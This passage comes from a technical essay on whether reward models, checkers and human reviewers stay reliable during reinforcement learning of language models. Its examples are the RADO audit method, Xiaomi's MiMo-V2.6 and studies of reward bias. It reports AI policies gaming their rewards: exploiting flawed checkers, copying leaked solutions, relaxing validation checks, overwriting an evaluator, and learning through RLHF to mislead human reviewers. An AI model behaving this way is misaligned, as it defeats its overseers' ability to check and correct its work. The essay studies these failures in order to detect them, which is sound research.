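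Cooper and EAPO instead update the reward model while the policy trains, and ARA searches in advance for ways the policy could exploit the reward model.

How long a round can safely last depends on how quickly the policy exploits a mistake. Gupta and Joshi describe a test of this by Egashira and colleagues, who planted flaws in a checker and swapped in a reliable one at regular intervals. Using the reliable checker every 10 steps turned a lasting plateau in accuracy into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it every 2 steps. Even then, the policy kept producing the text that triggered the flaw. Natural mistakes are probably harder to exploit than planted ones, but a round of hundreds of steps could still be too long.

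### How much accuracy checkers lose

Gupta and Joshi report that one checker's true negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejects, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the answers got stronger. The figures come from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 language models solved problems and judged one another's solutions without an answer key. The checker, Qwen2.5-72B, had the higher rate on mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and the lower rate on those by Qwen3-32B. Its false-acceptance rate therefore rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Even if it accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its training signal $J$ could not exceed 0.17.

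The researchers attribute this to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weaker models often contradict themselves or make other surface errors. A stronger model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution looks sound.

This comparison involves different models, so it only suggests what might happen to a checker as one policy improves. A stronger policy also makes fewer mistakes. If the weaker model gets 50 of 100 answers wrong and the stronger one gets 10 wrong, then at the measured rates the checker would accept 16 wrong answers from the weaker model and about 8 from the stronger one. The number of undeserved rewards can therefore fall while the remaining mistakes become much harder to correct.

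Replacing the checker with a more capable one may not help much. When Zhou and colleagues used checkers to filter solutions written by strong models, filtering with GPT-4o raised accuracy only slightly more than filtering with Qwen2.5-7B, and neither raised it by more than about 10 points. RADO's auditor starts from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. Its training and tools make it a different checker from the original model, but the result still gives reason to doubt that size alone would keep an auditor useful.

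Measurements taken while a policy trains are more direct. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained a process reward model on 10,000 attempts at tasks, then trained a policy against it. The reward on validation data kept rising, while the policy's success rate peaked and then fell. The paper attributes a similar stall in another run to the policy moving too far from the attempts used to train the reward model.

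Gupta and Joshi also cite *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, by Cui and colleagues (2025), for the finding that a process reward model trained in advance loses accuracy as reinforcement learning proceeds. PRIME, the system in that paper, instead updates the reward model throughout training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME grades each batch of answers by their outcomes and keeps only the questions that the policy sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. It then uses the outcomes to update a reward model that scores individual tokens.

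Frequent updates train such a reward model on the policy's current answers, but they don't identify which steps are sound. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) also calls for frequent updates as the policy changes, but notes that this kind of reward model is trained on complete answers and then used to score incomplete ones. PRIME's updates can therefore correct for a change in the policy and still treat the "£20 off" solution to the coat problem as a good example.

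Some other results in Gupta and Joshi's survey show the same decline:

- When a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. A strong judge showed no such trend.
- After a policy had trained against a process reward model, 43 per cent of its gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased its answers. Much of the gain had apparently come from wording.

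But checkers do not always get worse. In another study from the survey, a policy trained for 800 steps against programming tests that accepted some wrong programs. The share of rewards going to wrong programs did not grow, and accuracy on separate problems was unaffected. The policy apparently could not learn to exploit those gaps.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that learned and self-generated checkers lose accuracy as the policy changes, but only hypothesize that checkers that use reference answers do too. In RADO, this puts the reward model's score for the reasoning at greater risk than its score for the final answer.

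### Frozen and updated self-scorers

Updating a scorer helps only if the update adds reliable information. The clearest example is self-certainty, a reward for answers in which the model is confident about each next token. The scorer can be a frozen copy of the policy or the current policy.

In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the policy learned to exploit a frozen self-certainty scorer after about 100 steps, while training with a continually updated scorer remained stable for 150 steps. But in longer runs by other researchers, including He and colleagues, training with self-certainty collapsed. Gupta and Joshi list the conflicting results as an open disagreement.

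The difference in length may explain most of it. A frozen scorer has fixed weaknesses, so a policy can keep moving towards answers the scorer overrates. An updated scorer changes with the policy, which may make a particular weakness harder to exploit, but it also becomes more confident in whatever the policy repeats. Updating could therefore delay the failure without preventing it. Cooper's reward model, by contrast, stayed accurate when its updates used an answer key.

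### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Correcting a reward model also changes what the policy learns to do. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study what happens when a developer removes a single bias, such as a preference for long answers. The developer typically measures the bias on a fixed set of audited answers and subtracts it from the reward:

$$R' = R - g\phi$$

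Here $\phi$ is the feature to remove, such as answer length, and $g$ is how strongly the reward depends on that feature in the audited set. The correction removes the measured bias on those answers. The policy then trains on the corrected reward and writes different answers, for which the reward may depend differently on length, confidence or another feature.

With a penalty for drifting, the best policy for a reward $R$ gives each answer a probability proportional to

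$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}$$

with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$ as in DPO. Suppose the policy can give three answers to the coat problem, each equally likely at the start, and $\beta$ is 1. The reward model gives 2 points for being correct, but also 2 points for length and 3 for a confident tone:

| Answer | Original reward | Probability (%) | Reward without length bias | Probability (%) |
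|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100, long and cautious | 4 | 67 | 2 | 21 |
| £96, short and confident | 3 | 24 | 3 | 58 |
| £100, short and plain | 2 | 9 | 2 | 21 |

Removing the bias towards length raises the policy's error rate from 24 to 58 per cent, because the bias had been helping a correct answer score well against a confident wrong one. If the audited set contained only correct answers of different lengths, the correction would look like a complete success.

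The original bias can also return when training or selection favours unusual answers. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points per 100 tokens to the audited answers, which are of ordinary length, but 0.3 per 100 tokens to very long ones. Subtracting 0.1 per 100 tokens removes the bias from the audited answers but leaves 0.2 per 100 tokens in the very long ones. Length would then be favoured again if the policy started producing very long answers during training, or if a developer picked the highest-scoring of many answers.

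Lamparth and colleagues call a correction successful if it improves the policy's true quality without changing other irrelevant features of its answers. They call it bias substitution if another irrelevant feature changes and quality fails to improve, and overcorrection if quality falls without such a change. They prove that no score based only on the audited answers can distinguish these three outcomes, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every audited answer. An evaluator can distinguish them by measuring several features of the newly trained policy's answers. They reviewed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias successfully.

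They also demonstrated substitution in practice. Using GRPO, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, with the reward

$$R' = R - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the response. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting four times. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. With $\lambda$ at 0, both confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change rather than reinforcement learning itself.

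This is good evidence that correcting one fault can cause another, but the explanation is less certain. At a $\lambda$ of 4, each extra 100 tokens lowers the reward by 4 points, and caveats and intermediate reasoning take up tokens. The policy may have become overconfident and less accurate because it cut them, even if the reward model had no hidden preference for confidence. The remedy is similar in both cases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two policies, either by training them or by choosing their highest-scoring answers, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy.

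The same could happen to RADO's corrections. In the earlier example of a liability clause, an expert teaches the auditor, and through it the reward model, to reject the claim that courts never enforce limits on liability. During GRPO, the policy might then start claiming that limits never cover deliberate acts. This new claim would also lead to the right answer, and the reward model may never have been trained on an audited verdict about it.

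### What further rounds add to RADO

Tan and colleagues tested how many rounds of audit and correction RADO needs. They start counting rounds after an initial pass that trains the reward model on the auditor's labels, so even the one-round version trains it on audited pairs twice.

| Version | LegalBench | MMLU, medicine | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 73.86 | 75.36 | 66.79 |
| Best variant without an auditor | 77.33 | 75.21 | 76.72 |
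| One round | 77.28 | 78.21 | 76.64 |
| Two rounds | 81.11 | 80.54 | 81.52 |
| Three rounds | 81.23 | 79.91 | 82.32 |

On LegalBench and FinQA, one round of RADO does no better than the best variant without an auditor. The second round adds 3.83 points on LegalBench and 4.88 on FinQA, which accounts for all of RADO's advantage over that variant. On MMLU, RADO already leads the best variant without an auditor by 3 points after one round.

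The reason the second round matters so much is unclear. By then, the auditor has learned from more expert corrections, which may have made its labels good enough to help. But the second round also adds training data and another pass of training for the reward model. To separate these explanations, Tan and colleagues would need a version that received the same extra training without new corrections.

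The third round adds little. LegalBench rises by 0.12 points, which is too small to mean much. The paper's nine task scores for the two-round model average 81.01, not the printed 81.11, and that discrepancy is almost as large as the gain. MMLU falls by 0.63 points, which is fewer than two of the test's 272 questions. FinQA's gain of 0.80 points is larger, but Tan and colleagues report averages over three runs without saying how much the runs varied. They conclude that more rounds do not effectively improve performance and that the extra annotation is expensive.

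That conclusion applies to further audits of the same untrained policy. By the end of the second round, the reward model and the auditor may have learned most of what they can from its answers. A third round that audited answers from the trained policy might reveal new mistakes and help much more. It might instead find few new mistakes, which would be good evidence that RADO's audit still holds after the policy changes. The experiment does not show which would happen.

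A cheaper test would measure the reward model's errors before and after GRPO. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a checker's false acceptances and false rejections on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. For RADO, experts could identify 100 solutions with unsound reasoning from the policy before GRPO and 100 from the policy after it, then count how many in each set the reward model rejects. These samples would probably be large enough to detect a fall in the rejection rate from 80 to 60 per cent.

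### Audits during MiMo-V2.6's training

One recent system audits the policy's work throughout reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two large models trained mostly on programming, but also on office work, visual design and cybersecurity. The main form of reward hacking it reports is copying a published solution. For instance, a policy asked to repair a bug in an old version of a program might download a newer version and copy the fix, which passes the tests without solving the problem.

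Before training, Xiaomi removed leaked solutions from the programming environments and restricted network access. It then had an agent search for remaining ways to cheat, fixed what the agent found, and repeated the search until the agent could no longer cheat in any environment. During training, Xiaomi regularly audited the policy's trajectories, the full records of its attempts, and used the findings to repair the environments further.

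For many programming tasks, a language model grader also compares all 16 attempts at a task and can run its own tests. If it confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, the system sets that attempt's reward to zero before calculating the advantages. Suppose eight of the 16 attempts pass the tests, but two of those eight copied the answer. Xiaomi subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so without the audit all eight would receive an advantage of +0.5. With the audit, the mean falls to 0.375, so the six honest solutions receive +0.625 and the two copied ones −0.375, before further adjustments for quality. The audit can therefore discourage a new trick as soon as the grader recognises it.

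Xiaomi reports that the audit confirmed hacking in less than 2 per cent of trajectories throughout training for both models. This figure leaves out hacks that the audit missed, so the true rate could be higher. If the audit caught half of them, a reported rate of 2 per cent would mean a true rate of 4 per cent. Each training step uses about 25,000 trajectories, so even a rate of 2 per cent would mean about 500 trajectories with hacking per step.

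The figure also depends on what counts as hacking. In a separate comparison, Xiaomi found that policies trained without the online grader increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation checks and added speculative code to pass more tests. These shortcuts can make a program worse, but they don't involve copying an answer, so the count may not include them.

The reported share is below 2 per cent rather than zero, so some hacks apparently occurred even though the agent had found no remaining exploits before training. This supports Xiaomi's decision to keep auditing as the policy changed. A single later audit might not have been enough either. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Its first attempts to cheat failed and it largely stopped trying, so an audit at that point would have found little, but it later tried again and succeeded.

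Continuous auditing still depends on the auditor's ability to recognise a hack. In another study from the survey, a language model looked for artificial examples of hacking by coding agents. Comparing ten trajectories at once raised its macro-F1, a combined measure of missed hacks and false alarms, from 0.45 to 0.63 out of a possible 1. Xiaomi's grader also compares attempts and can run code, so it may do better. Inserting known hacks among the trajectories and counting how many the grader finds would show how far the 2 per cent figure might be below the true rate.

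## What human annotation can and cannot correct

If the reward model and the auditor both accept the "£20 off" solution to the coat problem, RADO can turn their shared mistake into a training label. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues compare the auditor's judgements with those of human experts, a step they call cross-verification. An expert can reverse the label before the reward model trains on it, but only if the expert sees the verdict and recognises the mistake.

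### Which verdicts reach the experts

RADO's reward model gives each solution 0 or 1 for its reasoning and 0 or 1 for its answer. The auditor then accepts or rejects the verdict. Experts mainly review the verdicts that the auditor rejects and the full-mark verdicts that it accepts:

| Reward model's scores | Auditor rejects the verdict | Auditor accepts the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for reasoning, 1 for the answer | Reviewed | Reviewed |
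| At least one 0 | Reviewed | Mostly not reviewed |

The experts read the auditor's judgement and the record of its searches and calculations. If the auditor went wrong, for example by passing the wrong numbers to a function, they correct its reasoning and label, and the case joins the auditor's training data. If the auditor was right to reject the verdict, they confirm the verdict as a bad example and add a good one to pair with it. Adding a good verdict helps when all eight verdicts on a solution contain the same mistake, because the models alone would have no sound verdict to pair with the bad ones.

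The selection suits the way RADO rewards the policy. Because the reward is the product of two scores, the policy earns a reward only when the reward model gives 1 for both, so every undeserved reward comes from a full-mark verdict. Over-reward also does more harm than under-reward, which is a good reason to spend most of the experts' time on full-mark verdicts.

The gap is in the bottom right of the table. Suppose the policy calculates that £80 is four fifths of the coat's price, so one fifth is £20 and the full price is £100. This is correct, but it looks a lot like the "£20 off" mistake. After experts have trained the auditor to reject that mistake, both models might reject the valid method too, with 0 for reasoning and 1 for the answer. The human correction would then have caused a new bias. The policy would earn nothing for a sound solution, and the verdict would probably never reach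 an expert.

Both worked examples in the RADO paper fall into this part of the table, since the reward model gives two 0s and the auditor agrees. In the financial example, the policy calculated an increase of 14.23 per cent instead of 14.197. Its reasoning section contained only the right figures and formula, and the arithmetic mistake came in the answer section. An expert might well have given the reasoning a 1, but the auditor approved the 0 on the grounds that any error justified it. Although the policy would have received no reward anyway because its answer was wrong, training on this verdict could teach the reward model to reject error-free reasoning.

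Tan and colleagues say they "mainly" select the other groups, so experts may have seen some low scores on which the models agreed, but the paper doesn't give the number.

### What the correction figures measure

People corrected about 20 per cent of the validated samples. This is not the auditor's error rate, because it combines outputs from the policy, the reward model and the auditor, and includes corrections to garbled text, passages in the wrong language and reasoning of fewer than 100 characters. The team also deliberately chose difficult cases in the later rounds.

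Some of the corrections concern the kind of bias that could start a self-reinforcing loop. The reviewers looked for cases where the reward model treated 14.0 and 14.3 as equivalent, or invented a justification for bad reasoning because it had the correct answer. The second mistake is especially likely when the model has the answer key, and an auditor given only the invented justification may accept it.

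Tan and colleagues found search errors in four of 500 hand-checked audits, or 0.8 per cent. If the 500 were a random sample, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate is about 0.2 to 2.0 per cent. But the auditor searched the web in only about a tenth of its audits, so perhaps 51 of the 500 involved a search, which would put the error rate among those at roughly 8 per cent. The 0.8 per cent figure also excludes any mistakes the auditor made without searching, including any it shared with the reward model.

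Another of the team's corrections treats the answer key as the final authority. When preparing the auditor's training data, the team found that 2.8 per cent of the retrieved documents conflicted with the key, and changed those documents to match it. This is sensible if the web page was wrong, but if the key was wrong, it removed evidence that could have revealed the error. Answer keys can be poor. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a study that found annotation errors in 62 per cent of a sample of problems about writing database queries.

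The paper also leaves unclear how much subject knowledge the reviewers had. It calls them human experts, but it credits the heavy workload of labelling to its first three authors, who work at a school of software and microelectronics. It gives no legal or medical qualifications for the people who corrected the labels. Anyone careful can correct garbled text or bad arithmetic, but it takes a lawyer to decide whether a waiver of punitive damages counts as a cap on liability, as in the paper's legal example.

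The final evaluation did use specialists. Three experts with doctoral-level training and backgrounds in finance rated 160 reasoning paths, which eight models had written for 20 FinQA questions. Their average ratings were 6.50, 6.30 and 6.40 on a scale from 1 to 7. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.68. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

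$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_{\text{chance}}}{1 - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $P$ is how often two raters give the same score. If these experts would have agreed half the time by chance, which is plausible when most scores are 6 or 7, a kappa of 0.68 means they agreed 84 per cent of the time. That is good agreement for a difficult task, but with only 20 questions it is weak evidence about other kinds of financial reasoning. Tan and colleagues do not report agreement between the people who corrected the training labels.

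The RADO paper compares the experts' overall average, 6.40, with the automatic judges' ratings of RADO, which range from 6.31 to 6.49, and concludes that the audit framework is a reliable proxy for professional judgement. Similar averages are weak evidence of that. Suppose four solutions deserve 7, 7, 5 and 5. An auditor that rates them 5, 5, 7 and 7 has the right average but gets every rating wrong. The comparison also mixes different questions, because the automatic ratings for finance cover the stock-prediction test as well as FinQA. The paper does not give the experts' ratings of the other seven models, so it does not show that the experts preferred RADO's reasoning.

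### No test without the experts

Tan and colleagues tested the effects of removing the auditor's tools, training without an auditor, changing the number of rounds and replacing the teacher model. They did not try removing the human corrections while keeping the auditor, so the effect of those corrections on bias and accuracy is untested.

The effect of human corrections may not be large. DeepSeekMath-V2 finished its training on automatic labels and still performed very well, and RADO's auditor seems to have added little without its tools. Perhaps the corrections help only in combination with tools, or perhaps the tools account for most of the improvement.

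A direct test would train three versions of RADO: one with corrections to the selected cases, one with the same number of corrections to randomly chosen cases, and one with no corrections. Experts who had not worked on the training data would then judge a random sample of verdicts from each version and count the mistakes that the reward model and the auditor both made.

### Hard cases for training, random cases for measurement

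Difficult cases are useful for training because the auditor has most to learn from them, but the error rate on those cases is a poor estimate of its overall error rate. Suppose experts review 3,000 difficult verdicts out of 10,000 and correct 20 per cent of them. Their review doesn't show how many of the other 7,000 verdicts are wrong. If 2 per cent are wrong, the overall error rate is 7.4 per cent, and if 30 per cent are wrong, it is 27 per cent.

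A random sample solves this problem, and the auditor's own judgements can make the estimate more precise. Suppose the auditor approves 90 per cent of 10,000 verdicts. Experts then judge a separate random sample of 400. The auditor approves 352 of these (88 per cent), but the experts approve only 328 (82 per cent). The auditor's approval rate is therefore 6 points too high, so the best estimate of the share of the 10,000 that experts would approve is 90 − 6, or 84 per cent.

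This is prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. The estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{f}_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (f_j - y_j)$$

The $N$ values of $\tilde{f}$ are the auditor's judgements on the verdicts that nobody else has checked, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The $n$ values of $f$ and $y$ are the auditor's and the experts' judgements on the random sample. The second average measures how much more often the auditor approves than the experts do, so subtracting it removes the bias, whatever caused it.

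The expert labels alone would have given an estimate of 82 per cent. The correction raises this to 84 because the sample happened to contain fewer verdicts of the sort that the auditor approves. How much precision this adds depends on the variance of the auditor's errors, since the 95 per cent interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{f-y}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}}$$

where $\sigma_{f-y}^2$ is the variance of $f - y$ and $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the auditor's judgements. If the auditor's only mistakes in the sample are 24 undeserved approvals, the margin is 2.4 points, compared with 3.8 for the expert labels alone. The experts would have to judge nearly 1,000 verdicts to do as well without the auditor.

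An auditor that makes many mistakes in both directions is much less useful. Suppose it wrongly approves 48 of the 400 and wrongly rejects 24. It is still 6 points too generous on balance, but the margin grows to 4.2 points, which is worse than ignoring the auditor. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much weight to give the predictions. With a weight $\lambda$, the formula becomes

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{f}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - \lambda f_j)$$

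A $\lambda$ of 1 gives the original method, and a $\lambda$ of 0 uses only the expert labels. In the last example, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.35, and the margin falls to 3.6 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the weighted version to evaluate language models, and notes that any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased even when the automatic scorer is biased.

The method requires that the checked and unchecked verdicts come from the same population and that the auditor has not trained on the checked ones. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) used housing-price data to show what happens when these conditions fail. When they reused a model's training data, the intervals were too narrow. When the chance that a label was missing depended on the label's value, every method gave biased estimates, including one that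 used only the labelled data.

RADO's corrected cases are unsuitable for measuring the auditor, because the team selected them by their scores and then trained the auditor on them. A developer would need to set aside a random sample for measurement. After measuring the auditor on it, the developer could add the sample to the training data. The next measurement would then need a new sample, which would be necessary anyway once the policy had changed.

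Knowing that the auditor is 6 points too generous does not show which approvals are wrong. A random sample of 400 verdicts would also probably miss a mistake that occurs once in 1,000, so random checks cannot replace the search for difficult cases. They can, however, cover the low scores on which both models agree, which RADO's selection misses. If 5 per cent of those scores are mistaken, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one mistake.

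### Labels for a fifth of the problems

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that the choice of cases matters for training. They trained policies on about 17,000 maths problems and used true answers for 20 per cent of them. Each policy attempted every problem eight times, and its majority answer served as the label for problems without a true answer.

A true answer is most valuable where the majority answer would teach the policy something very different. Wang and colleagues measure this by comparing the advantages that GRPO would calculate from each label:

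$$s = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{G} (A_i - \tilde{A}_i)^2}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$ under the true answer, $\tilde{A}_i$ is its advantage under the majority answer, and $G$ is the number of attempts. In the earlier example of five answers of £96, two of £100 and one of £64, $s$ is about 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7 for eight attempts. If five attempts gave £96 and none gave £100, $s$ would be only 2.8, because the true answer would stop the model from being trained toward £96 but leave no correct attempt to reinforce. If the majority answer were right, $s$ would be 0 and the label would be wasted.

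Calculating $s$ requires the true answer, so the researchers' method, CARE, predicts $s$ instead, with small classifiers that use the policy's internal activations, the length of its attempts and how much the attempts agree. CARE keeps the majority answer for the problems where it seems most reliable, and gives it less weight when the classifier's confidence is lower. Of the remaining problems, CARE obtains true answers for those with the highest predicted $s$ and drops the others.

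The researchers compared CARE with several alternatives, including a version that calculated $s$ from the answer key instead of predicting it. The average scores over six maths benchmarks were:

| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| True answers for a random 20% | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| True answers for the 20% with the highest actual $s$ | 22.76 | 34.95 | 39.51 |
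| CARE, with true answers for 20% | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
| True answers for all | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

Providing true answers for a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference, and training still collapsed. CARE prevented the collapse with the same number of labels and scored within 1.0 to 4.1 points of training that used true answers for every problem.

But CARE does more than choose labels well. It also drops problems whose majority answers look unreliable, while the random version trains on the majority answer for every problem without a true one. The third row of the table isolates the choice of labels, since that version also kept all the other majority answers. It beat random labelling by 2.8 points on the 4-billion-parameter model and 4.1 on the largest, but did not help the smallest. (On a set of logic puzzles, the same kind of selection did help the smallest model,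 which scored 14.71 compared with 6.40 for random labels.)

Leaving out bad labels can matter as much as getting good ones. Even random selection did better when the researchers trained only on the problems with true answers. RADO corrects some of the auditor's labels but has no comparable rule for discarding doubtful ones that no expert has reviewed, though adding one would take no expert time.

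Wang and colleagues took their labels from an existing answer key, so the labels were almost always right. An expert reviewing an auditor's judgement has no such guarantee, and might be most likely to make mistakes on the problems that also mislead the models.

### When a model persuades its reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported an early experiment showing how training can make a model's mistakes harder for people to detect. The experiment used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a policy trains against a reward model that imitates human ratings. People judged outputs that small models, with 7 billion parameters, produced before and after training.

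For one task, 35 people recruited online had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, which came with an argument from the model. For the other, 10 students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

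Training made the outputs more convincing but barely more correct. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with a task-specific reward model, and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with a more general one. On the programming task, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. With the task-specific reward model, reviewers' overall error rate on the reading task rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than chance.

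The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote less readable programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try. Reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers imitated this by basing the reward on each program's two simplest tests, so the reward had the same weakness as the reviewers' testing.

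The time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too long to read carefully in three minutes, so reviewers had to rely on the model's argument. RADO's reviewers may have had more time, and many of its questions are shorter. But a contract or an annual report can be much longer than these passages, and reviewers would be just as tempted to rely on the model's account of it.

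Such errors are particularly bad for training because they follow the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that scored 72.02 per cent on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40 per cent of questions, and 75.85 per cent when the rewards had no errors. In another study they cover, the wrong labels were a model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, and a correction designed for random errors failed. Only rechecking the labels solved the problem. When a reviewer accepts a policy's mistake because the argument for it is persuasive, the label will resemble those wrong answers much more than random noise.

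### Showing reviewers evidence instead of conclusions

RADO's experts read the auditor's reasoning, tool use and final judgement, so they may be inclined to agree with the auditor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a persuasive explanation could lead reviewers to always defer to an AI assistant, in which case the human check would add nothing.

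*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested different kinds of assistance for people checking the factual accuracy of AI outputs. Having an assistant made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and conclusion. When it showed only search results and evidence, their trust better matched its reliability.

For RADO, this suggests that experts should first see only the question, the source documents, the policy's solution and the auditor's search results, and record their own verdict. They could then read the auditor's judgement and full reasoning, which they need in order to correct it, and change their verdict if the reasoning reveals something they missed. If the system kept each expert's first and final verdicts, a developer could also measure how often experts abandoned a correct verdict after reading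 the auditor's reasoning.

Jain and colleagues also found that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone. Suppose an AI judge is confident about 80 per cent of cases and gets 95 per cent of those right, but gets only 60 per cent of the others right. A person gets 85 per cent of both groups right. The AI alone is 88 per cent accurate. If the person decides the cases the AI is unsure about, accuracy rises to 93 per cent.

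Sending only low-confidence cases to people uses their time efficiently, but it does little to prevent a self-reinforcing bias loop. The mistakes that drive the loop are those on which the reward model and the auditor confidently agree, so this rule would keep them from human review. RADO's rule of sending accepted full marks to experts is better at getting these mistakes reviewed.

Review by more than one person can also help, provided their errors are as independent as possible. Two experts who discuss the case first, or read the same persuasive explanation, are more likely to make the same mistake, so they should judge separately, with a third expert to settle disagreements. Nobody seems to have tested blind or independent review inside a loop like RADO's, so the evidence for it comes from studies of people doing other checking tasks.

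A developer can estimate how many mistakes reviewers miss by planting verdicts with known mistakes among those they review. Suppose the reviewers catch 70 per cent of the planted mistakes and never reject a sound verdict. In the earlier calculation, they judged 84 per cent of verdicts sound. If they also catch only 70 per cent of natural mistakes, the 16 per cent they judged unsound implies a true figure of about 23 per cent, which leaves only 77 per cent sound. Prediction-powered inference cannot reveal this difference, because it treats the experts' judgements as the truth. Planted mistakes are also likely to be easier to spot than those a policy has learned to hide, so even 77 per cent may be too high.
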